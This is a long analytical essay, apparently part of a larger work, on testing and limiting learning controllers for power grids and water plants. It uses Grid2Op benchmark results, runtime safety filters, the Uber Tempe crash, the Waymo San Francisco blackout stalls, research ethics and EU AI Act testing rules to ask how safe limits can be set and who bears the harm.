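RL2Grid is a set of standard tasks built on Grid2Op, in which the controller has to keep a grid running for a month. Marchesini and colleagues designed it with grid operators. They tested several general-purpose algorithms, including PPO, which improves a policy in small steps. They also tested versions that, like human operators, do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit and restore the original layout once the danger has passed. The table gives the average share of the month that PPO survived when it could choose from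 50 promising switching actions.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | PPO, idle when lines are safe | PPO, restoring the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, line failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

No other algorithm tested scored above 29 per cent on the larger grids. Training was limited to 48 hours, so longer training might raise the scores.

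Marchesini and colleagues also used the Lagrangian method to give a version of PPO explicit limits on overloads and on failures to meet demand. Even on the smallest grid, it controlled the network badly and had worse overloads than agents with no stated limits. The researchers suspect that the limits made the task too hard to optimise. An algorithm can therefore fail to learn to respect a limit even when engineers have specified it correctly.

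Specialised methods do much better on the smallest grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a board-game program that searches ahead through possible sequences of moves. Their best version survived an average of 98.4 per cent of a four-week run, compared with 10.5 per cent for doing nothing. It needed about 40 million training steps, equivalent to 380 years of grid operation at five minutes per step. An improved version of PPO reached 91.8 per cent after about 100,000 steps, or nearly a year.

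Unrestricted trial and error would never get that far on a real grid. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) found that a controller choosing switching actions at random lasted 1.6 steps, or about eight minutes, on the 14-substation grid.

Their own method trains a neural network to predict how heavily loaded the worst line will be one step after each action. The controller then considers only the actions with the lowest predicted loads. In five test weeks, it kept the smallest grid running throughout, and kept a grid with 36 substations running for 88 per cent of the week. On a grid with 118 substations and an adversary that could disconnect up to three lines at a time, it kept the power on for 22 per cent of the week. The best competing method, which engineers had built for that grid, kept it running for 36 per cent of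 the week, or two and a half days.

A controller can also score well in Grid2Op by operating in ways that would be dangerous elsewhere. Zetto and colleagues' controller learned fastest and most steadily when given only the loads on the lines. But in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the cascade included generators disconnecting because voltages rose too high. A controller given only line loads could have missed that danger.

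Marchesini and colleagues list other differences from real operation. Grid2Op uses realistic but synthetic data, and lets controllers make connections that real substations don't allow. It tests failures by disconnecting lines at random, so a controller can keep the simulated grid running for a month without ever satisfying the N-1 rule. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids a significant remaining challenge.

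### A filter that checks each action

If a policy can't reliably learn the limits, engineers can enforce them separately. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a safety filter on Grid2Op. It works as follows:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, which is either to disconnect one line or to do nothing.
2. The filter simulates the action one step ahead and calculates the load on every line.
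3. If no line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the filter blocks it and the controller does nothing.

Malik's main text describes a more ambitious fourth step, in which the filter searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one, but the implementation notes give the simpler rule.

Malik compared a plain PPO policy with a hierarchical one, which chooses broader goals from a short list and leaves the details to a lower layer. Malik trained the policies only on the 14-substation grid. Each test run lasted at most 200 steps, or under 17 hours.

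| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal conditions | Plain policy | 164 | 92% | – |
| | Plain policy with filter | 188 | 89% | – |
| | Random actions with filter | 102 | 96% | – |
| Small grid, one line forced out | Plain policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Plain policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
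| Larger grid, no retraining | Plain policy | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Plain policy with filter | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical policy | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After a line failure, the filter tripled the plain policy's survival. But lines still reached 114 per cent of their limits on average, although the filter was meant to keep them below 98. When a failure has already overloaded a line, doing nothing is also unsafe, so a filter that can only block actions has no safe option.

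The hierarchical policy survived every run after a line failure, but the filter blocked only one of its actions in every four runs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the policy. Results for that policy without the filter under the same conditions would show how much the filter added, but Malik gives none.

On the larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, even the plain policy with no filter, so that test can't show whether the filter prevents blackouts. Malik says this grid has 118 buses, but its 59 lines and 37 loads match the 36-substation grid in RL2Grid. The paper also contains a leftover note about replacing two missing charts, so its numbers need an independent check.

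The filter's deeper limitation is that it doesn't check whether the grid would survive the loss of a component. If each of the three lines into the city carries 80 MW, every line is at 80 per cent of its limit and the filter allows the action, even though losing one line would black out the city. To enforce the N-1 rule, the filter would also have to simulate the loss of each component for every action it checked.

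### When the filter's own model is wrong

In Malik's tests, the filter used the simulator's own model to predict what the simulator would do. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute or a cautious approximation.

The size of the margin then depends on how accurate the substitute is. Suppose the errors in its predictions of line load are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the filter approves an action predicted to load a line to 95 per cent of its limit, the line has about a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding that limit. To reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000, the filter would have to reject any action predicted to load the line above about 87 per cent, leaving about an eighth of its capacity unused.

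Even that is optimistic, because training steers a policy towards the model's errors. If the model shows a switch as closed when it is open, its predictions may be wrong by far more than 3 points on many lines at once.

Errors in models of well-understood physics may do less harm. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States. They trained voltage controllers on deliberately inaccurate grid models and tested them on accurate ones. In the least accurate model, the impedance of every line, which determines how power divides among the lines, was off by up to 20 per cent. On a simulated 200-bus grid, the controllers still brought voltages back within 5 per cent of normal, usually with a single action.

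Shi and colleagues trained another controller on a simplified model of New England's grid with 20 combinations of failed equipment, then tested it on ten new combinations. It corrected the voltages with a single action in all 5,000 cases.

These are good results for controllers that have to work with imprecise line data. But all the tests took place in simulation and checked the controllers' own robustness, with no separate filter. The researchers also knew which quantities were wrong and by how much. No range of impedances accounts for an unmeasured line or a relay missing from the model.

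Engineers can therefore state limits with more confidence for a capped price rise than for switching a heavily loaded line, even if the filter predicts that every line will stay within its rating.

### When each operator is safe but all of them together are not

A filter on one company's controller usually assumes that everyone else's behaviour is fixed. The RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) examined what happens when many operators change their behaviour at once.

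In a simplified model, generating companies decide how much to produce, and companies that supply groups of customers decide how much demand to take on. Each company tries to do well for itself, but all lose when production and demand don't match. The companies take turns revising their decisions, and they usually pick a good option but occasionally a poor one.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could consider every possible level of production or demand, while those without it could consider only levels close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues varied the number of AI-equipped operators and ran each version 50 times, for 1,000 turns.

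With up to three AI-equipped operators of each kind, the system's total score rose steadily and ended at around −16,000, close to the best possible score of about zero. As the number of these operators grew further, more and more runs fell to about −4.5 million and stayed there. An operator restricted to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next operator can usually correct, but one free to choose from the full range sometimes makes a mistake too large for the others to offset.

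Restricting the AI-equipped operators to nearby options prevented the collapse, but the score settled at about −970,000, well below what a few unrestricted operators had achieved. Limiting the size of each change was useful, but this limit was too tight. The right limit would depend on how many other operators were making large changes, which no single operator can know.

"AI" in this experiment means little more than a wider choice of actions. When Tapia and colleagues instead let AI make operators faster, keep them connected more reliably or choose the best option more often, no such collapse occurred. They couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and their own model leaves out overloaded lines and cascades. The experiment is a reason to test controllers together, but it provides little evidence of how likely a real grid is to fail this way.

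RAND recommends test environments where companies can try AI before using it on the grid, and a requirement to report any use of AI on the grid. Reporting would give operators some of the missing information, because they would know which of their neighbours had handed decisions to software.

### Learning controllers on live networks

Some controllers trained by machine learning already run on live grids. *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (Fukuzawa, 2026) describes one that the Japanese company Chubu Electric Power Grid has used since 16 May 2023. Engineers calculated the best settings of transformers, generators and other equipment for the grid conditions recorded over a year, then trained a model to reproduce those settings. The model now receives live data and helps operators control the voltage.

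This controller learns only offline, so it runs a fixed policy on the live grid. Its use there shows that operators will accept advice from a trained model, but doesn't test whether anyone can set safe limits for exploration.

The drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, a Canadian town of about 8,000 people, comes closer. The project began with a small pilot plant inside the main facility (University of Alberta, 2020, *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient*). *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that by June 2025, software from the company RL Core was adjusting how much treatment chemical the plant used and how often it washed its filters. Plant operators set the range within which the software could make changes.

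Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports that chemical use fell by 13 per cent and the water wasted in washing filters fell by 15 per cent. The company's software now runs in three plants in western Canada, according to Amii's *From Research to Reality*.

This software does keep learning in use. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, it starts with a year or two of a plant's records and then adapts as new sensor readings arrive. An operator can take over at any time. One of the founders gives the example of a football match, which the operator knows will raise demand but the software doesn't account for.

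But neither WaterWorld nor Hemmadi says whether the software ever tries a dose mainly to learn its effect. It may only choose the dose it currently estimates to be best and learn from the results. That can be enough if changes in the incoming water keep the data varied, as changes in stock did for the retailer's bidding agent.

At the same plant, Janjua and White showed the value of continued learning by comparing a program that predicted sensor readings after training only on old records with one that kept learning as new readings came in. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, had no simulator of the plant, so they built substitutes from its sensor records. Their neural networks produced believable readings for only 50 to 100 steps, or less than two minutes at one step a second. A simpler method that replayed similar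 moments from the records did better. Both teams only predicted readings and never changed a setting at the plant, and Coblin and colleagues cite safety as one reason experiments there were difficult.

Operators at Drayton Valley could state useful limits without a good simulator because years of experience had shown them which doses were safe. This is encouraging for supervised rollout, but it is weaker support for exploring a power network, where a rare combination of switch positions may never have been used before and operators may have only seconds to respond.

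### Testing the limits before relying on them

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has built a field-test network that falls between a simulator and a city's grid. It is a section at the edge of the laboratory's own grid, with real loads, generators and batteries. According to T&D World, a single connection links it to the rest of the campus, so engineers can disconnect it and run it alone. A trial can fail there without disturbing the two neutron research facilities that the campus grid supplies.

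The team is using it to test a control platform that groups 50 pieces of equipment into five hubs. A utility plans to install the platform in its own test facility in 2027. Steven Campbell, the technical lead, says that laboratory emulation always leaves "the possibility of overlooking something". T&D World doesn't describe the platform as a learning system, but a learning controller could be tested on such a network in the same way. The tests could include real relays and voltage fluctuations, but not a cascade across several states or the reactions of a million customers.

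The disagreement over safe limits has lasted partly because most tests give the controller, the filter and the grid the same list of possible failures. Investigators could get better evidence from reports of past blackouts and near misses by checking whether the limits in force beforehand would have ruled out the actions that led to each one. If they would have in nearly every case, the main task is to enforce known limits, but if many accidents involved something nobody had listed, better filters won't be enough.

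A utility could also test a filter in its control room without letting it control anything. The filter would predict the result of each switching action operators were about to take, and engineers would record how often it approved one that then broke a limit. At 20 actions a day, 150 days without such an error would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would take 41 years on one grid, so the test would reveal common errors but not the rarest ones.

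The hardest test would need an isolated network and two teams. The first team would write down the safe limits and build the filter. The second would then change the network without telling the first, for example by altering a relay setting, adding unmeasured solar panels or connecting another company's controller. A learning controller would explore the network with the filter in place, and the teams would compare its record with that of human operators facing the same hidden changes.

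## Failures that simulation does not reveal and who bears them

A test with hidden changes can expose dangers that a filter's designers overlooked, if someone on the other team thinks of them. But such tests measure only line loads and blackouts, so a controller can pass them all and still harm people in ways those measurements don't capture.

### An optimal policy that keeps cutting off one neighbourhood

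Nashed and colleagues describe how this could happen at a power plant whose model contains no errors. The controller may have the correct probability of a power shortage in some neighbourhood and choose the best action given that probability. But shortages there may be common because the local equipment has been neglected for years, and such neglect can correlate with residents' race.

Suppose the controller of the plant with four neighbourhoods has to disconnect one of them on each of 40 hot evenings a year, and receives a penalty of 10 for every neighbourhood without power. Three neighbourhoods have sound equipment. The fourth has an old transformer that fails later in the evening one time in five if left connected. The penalty for disconnecting a sound neighbourhood is therefore 12 on average, because the fourth may lose power as well, compared with 10 for disconnecting the fourth.

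| | Always disconnect the fourth | Take turns | Repair the transformer, then take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings without power in the fourth | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Evenings without power in each of the others | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost per year | 400 | 460 | 400, plus the repair |

The controller picks the fourth neighbourhood every time. A simulator with perfect transition probabilities would confirm that this is the cheapest policy available, and so would more data on the transformer. Neither would reveal the repair as an option, because it is not among the controller's actions and the state does not record why the supply fails.

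A simulator could still reveal that one neighbourhood has outages on 40 evenings and another has none, if somebody made it count outages by neighbourhood. Nashed and colleagues think such audits could detect these patterns, though in 2023 they knew of no research on how to audit sequential systems this way. But a count would not show how outages affect a resident who depends on medical equipment.

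Designers can't include everything that might matter, because adding one yes-or-no fact about each of ten neighbourhoods multiplies the number of states by 1,024. Nashed and colleagues observe that designers often decide what to leave out by instinct and rarely write down their reasons.

Running the policy on the real plant does not automatically reveal the harm either, because the plant's records list the decisions on all 40 evenings as correct. Somebody has to listen to the residents and connect their complaints to the controller.

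### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was at the wheel to take over if necessary. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents.

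The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. At each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

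The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case the alarm was false. After that second, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. The employee had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

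The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's poor safety management. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars used the same frequency. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The NTSB also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as factors.

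Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route that included this road about 50,000 times. That is about 560,000 miles, or 0.2 per cent of the distance in the RAND calculation, which is far too little to learn much about the risk of a death. But it was more than enough to show that people cross in the middle of the road. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The company used motorised dummies to train drivers for this hazard, but its software didn't take it into account.

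Simulation could have exposed the fault. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber re-created the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

These successes came when everyone knew what to simulate. The type of simulator also matters. Volvo's assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. If Uber had tested its original software in a simulator that always supplied the correct label, "pedestrian", the software would have kept the woman's earlier positions and might have predicted her path. To reproduce the failure, the simulator would also have had to reproduce the errors in classifying a person with a bicycle.

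### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, and some cars stood waiting in already crowded streets.

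Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but this caused the cars no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual, and at 5.55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

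Accounts of "over 1,500" stalled robotaxis, such as the one from SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, seem to mistake stops for cars.

The consequences for other people appear in the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services as well:

- A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
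- Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first warned robotaxi companies to avoid the area.
- Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- In seven reported incidents, cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One waited for most of a 53-minute call.

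The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The power cut itself would have slowed emergency services, and the SFMTA says it cannot neatly separate that effect from the effect of the cars. It also believes the count is too low because staff put emergency work before paperwork.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". A simulator that tests one car at a time would also show no software failure, because each car handled its dark traffic signal as its designers intended. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars shared a limited number of human helpers.

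A very simple simulation can reproduce that. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help after every hour of driving. The workers receive about 13 requests a minute and can handle 40, so about 13 cars are stopped at any moment. In a power cut, each car asks after every 15 minutes of driving. The workers fall behind until each car waits about five minutes for an answer and about 200 cars are stopped. Requests per hour of driving have risen fourfold, but the number of stopped cars has risen about fifteenfold.

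Even this example leaves out the congestion that stationary cars cause. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and its remote helpers treat every car separately.

The theorems on mentors assume instant answers, which one operator at one plant may come close to providing. But when hundreds of copies of a system share their mentors, a situation unfamiliar to one copy may be unfamiliar to all of them, and they will all request help at the same time. In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

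A simulator with a realistic queue could still have missed the most serious harm. If it scored only collisions, it would have given a perfect score to a car stopped at a junction. To record the harm, its designers would have had to include an ambulance behind the car and a patient waiting for the ambulance.

Waymo says its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. In explaining the failure, it doesn't mention rehearsing for a city-wide cut. According to the SFMTA, dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

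So the main conditions behind both failures were known beforehand. Uber's drivers had met people crossing in the middle of the road, and San Francisco's dispatchers had already waited on Waymo's hotline. This counts against the strongest version of Nashed and colleagues' claim, that deployment is the only systematic way to find harmful outcomes. Engineers could have found both failures by simulating those conditions. It is less clear that anyone would have picked them out from the thousands of other things that can go wrong on a street. In both cases, the first warning came from deployment, and the company did not act on it in time.

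### Taking part without agreeing to

Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) called the weekend of the blackout "an extraordinary experiment". It was unplanned, and it involved a patient who was waiting for an ambulance and had not agreed to take part.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues examined systems that run experiments by themselves. They considered the ethical questions urgent because such systems were reaching infrastructure that large populations depend on, including transport and health care. In a conventional trial, researchers decide beforehand who may receive which treatment, and can explain this to a review board and the participants. A learning controller makes these choices as it runs. The plant's engineers could tell households that the controller will sometimes raise prices to learn from the result,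 but not whose price it will raise or when.

If no one intervenes, a controller may also distribute its experiments unfairly. Suppose its reward function sets the cost of a lost kilowatt-hour at 10 dollars in a business district and 2 dollars in a poor neighbourhood, because businesses lose more money in a power cut. A controller that minimises the cost of learning will then run its riskiest trials in the poor neighbourhood, although the whole city will benefit from what it learns.

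The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a way to judge such cases in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to readily judge its risks and benefits. By this definition, a widely used controller is still experimental if it learns by trying unfamiliar actions. Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for introducing experimental technology responsibly, based on the ethics of medical research. They include having no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, monitoring the results, being willing to stop, informing the people affected, giving them some influence, and sharing risks and benefits fairly. The table applies five others to the two cases.

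| Condition | Uber in Tempe | Waymo in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the risks | Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Unsure cars stopped, but sometimes in the road |
| Increase the scale deliberately | Using one employee per car let Uber run more cars | A rule from early deployment remained as the fleet grew |
| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | The governor allowed testing by executive order, without a safety review | A state commission approved the service, and city agencies objected |
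| Let people withdraw | Other road users could only stay away | Other road users could only stay away |
| Reverse the harm or compensate for it | Nobody could reverse a death | Nobody could give the patient back 40 minutes |

San Francisco's objection to Waymo's commercial permit bears on how foreseeable the harm was. The city applied to the state commission for a new hearing, complaining that the permit did not limit the number of cars or require Waymo to report the many times the cars interfered with traffic.

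In both cases, the people at risk differed from the people who benefited. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so other people on the road in Tempe got no immediate benefit. The woman who died had no home address, according to the local fire service. In San Francisco, passengers got a ride and the company got fares and data, but the delays also affected bus passengers, dispatchers and a patient who may never have used a robotaxi.

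Requiring consent from every pedestrian would be unreasonable, however. Learner drivers also put strangers at risk without asking them, and society accepts this because learners need a permit and insurance, and because people know roughly how dangerous learners are. Van de Poel's framework likewise relies largely on information, public approval and a say in the experiment, since individual consent is seldom practical when a technology affects a whole population. By that standard, Uber's fault in Tempe was exposing people to a risk that nobody had measured and that nobody outside the company was required to check, rather than failing to get each person's consent.

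### The cost of holding a system back

Keeping a better system off the road also harms people, and they did not consent either. In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads, and the NTSB told the Senate that the large majority of these deaths could be directly linked to human error. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and halved the deaths on those miles, each year of delay in deploying them would lead to about 1,800 preventable deaths. None of the victims would know that a different decision could have saved them, which makes this harm easier to ignore than a death in a test.

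*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, compares introducing self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of its scenarios, the earlier introduction saved more lives, partly because the cars improve faster once they are in use.

Waymo told San Francisco's city legislators that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the city. If that figure is even roughly right, taking the cars off the road because of the power cut would probably injure more people than it protected. Waymo's own figure counts only crashes, so it leaves out harm to patients whose ambulances arrive late. But the delays on one bad evening would have to be very harmful to outweigh years of avoided crashes.

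The argument was much weaker for Uber in 2018, when nobody had shown that its cars were safer than human drivers. The cars might have become safer one day, but Uber did not have to test them with so few safeguards to get there. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay before braking and reported no increase in false alarms at its new top testing speed of 25 miles per hour, so at least at low speed, it could have had these safeguards earlier with little drawback.

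Refusing to let a system learn can also do harm. A fixed policy at the plant would go on cutting off the neighbourhood with the old transformer every hot evening. Waymo's confirmation rule was an old precaution that no longer suited the size of its fleet, and experience on the street led the company to change it. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager explaining that during a regional power cut, the company can now tell its cars that they don't need to contact a remote worker at dark signals. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests.

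The change removes the human check along with the queue. If remote workers used to stop some cars from pulling out at the wrong moment, those cars will now pull out. The company has accepted some risk of collisions to reduce the risk of blocked streets, and it can measure the size of each effect only through further driving.

The change also did not prepare the fleet for the next unusual day. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars had to be towed after that year's Fourth of July celebrations. The company said their batteries had run down while they were stuck in heavy traffic. Learning from deployment had corrected the earlier fault, but the same kind of obstruction happened again for a different reason.

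### What European law requires of real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes several of van de Poel's conditions compulsory for some tests. Article 60 covers tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market, outside the supervised programmes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. The company has to:

- write a testing plan and get approval from a national authority, whose silence for 30 days generally counts as approval
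- finish within six months, or twelve if it explains why it needs longer
- have qualified people oversee the test
- protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability
- ensure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions
- report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger at once

Article 61 requires informed consent. Before the test starts, participants must learn its purpose, its expected duration, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for the reversal of a decision. They may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason. (The Act makes an exception for some law enforcement tests.)

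High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes safety components as parts that protect the infrastructure or the public but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A safety filter on a power grid would fit that description well. A controller that sets prices fits it less clearly, although the Act's general definition also covers components whose failure endangers people.

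If the rules do apply to the plant's controller, a trial of price rises could probably meet them, because households could sign up and the operator could cancel a price rise. But the time limit would allow only one summer, and a coin toss on each hot evening would yield about 20 price rises, far too few for a precise estimate.

A trial of line switching would be harder to fit into these rules. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, but if a switching action trips the network, people across the city lose power, and most of them are not participants. The reversibility requirement also covers only the system's decisions, not their consequences. An operator can close a switch again in seconds, but that doesn't undo the harm to someone on a ventilator at home.

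Articles 60 and 61 of the Act apply only before a system goes on the market or into service. If the system keeps learning afterwards, changes that the company planned and documented in its original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they require no new assessment. An operator whose system is officially in service therefore needs no consent under Article 61 to let it explore on a live grid for years.

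The Act also exempts safety components of critical infrastructure from the duty to assess who might be harmed. That duty requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and to name the groups it is likely to affect. Self-driving cars fall mainly under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles, so Articles 60 and 61 would not have governed Uber's tests or Waymo's service even if they had taken place in Europe.

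Under the Act's own timetable, most of its provisions, including Articles 60 and 61, started to apply on 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems in infrastructure, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to start the same day, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those duties to 2 December 2027. On that schedule, as of December 2026, the rules for testing apply, but most of the rules for the finished system will not apply for another year.

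American rules have developed mainly in response to incidents. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, companies could choose whether to send the federal road safety agency a safety self-assessment. Sixteen had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended making the assessments compulsory and having the agency evaluate them. Since July 2026, a 2024 California law has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds. Before then, a dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on one call during the power cut.

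### Finding out who is harmed

In 2023, Nashed and colleagues listed "Who is harmed?" among the questions they found unstudied. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, have partly answered it for robotaxis by comparing 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving for each type of crash. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent with driverless cars, and those that injured cyclists and those that injured motorcyclists were each 82 per cent less frequent. People outside the cars therefore seem to benefit too, which weakens the complaint that they only bear the risk.

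These figures group people by how they travel. They don't show whether crashes disproportionately affect poorer districts or people who use wheelchairs. They also don't cover harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as blocking an ambulance.

The San Francisco records cover some of that harm, but the city did not design them to measure it. They show which services the cars obstructed but include very little about the people waiting for those services. Waymo has more detailed data on each stop but has claimed that it is confidential. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic. The SFMTA has asked the state to make public the number, duration and location of such stops. With the locations, researchers could at least compare neighbourhoods.

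For power grids, even a partial answer like this seems to be missing. Studies of learned controllers on simulated grids mostly report how long the grid survived and how heavily loaded its lines were, not which customers lost power. Nashed and colleagues suspect that companies have little incentive to investigate, since the research would be expensive and could put people at risk.

But it takes far fewer observations to measure how unevenly a common harm is distributed than to rule out a rare disaster. Suppose a plant's operator disconnects one of four neighbourhoods on each of 40 evenings. If the choice were random and even, the neighbourhood with the old transformer would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of being cut off on 20 or more evenings. One summer of records would therefore be enough to expose a policy that picks it half the time, without any exploratory actions. The operator would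 only have to record disconnections by neighbourhood and show the list to someone outside the company.
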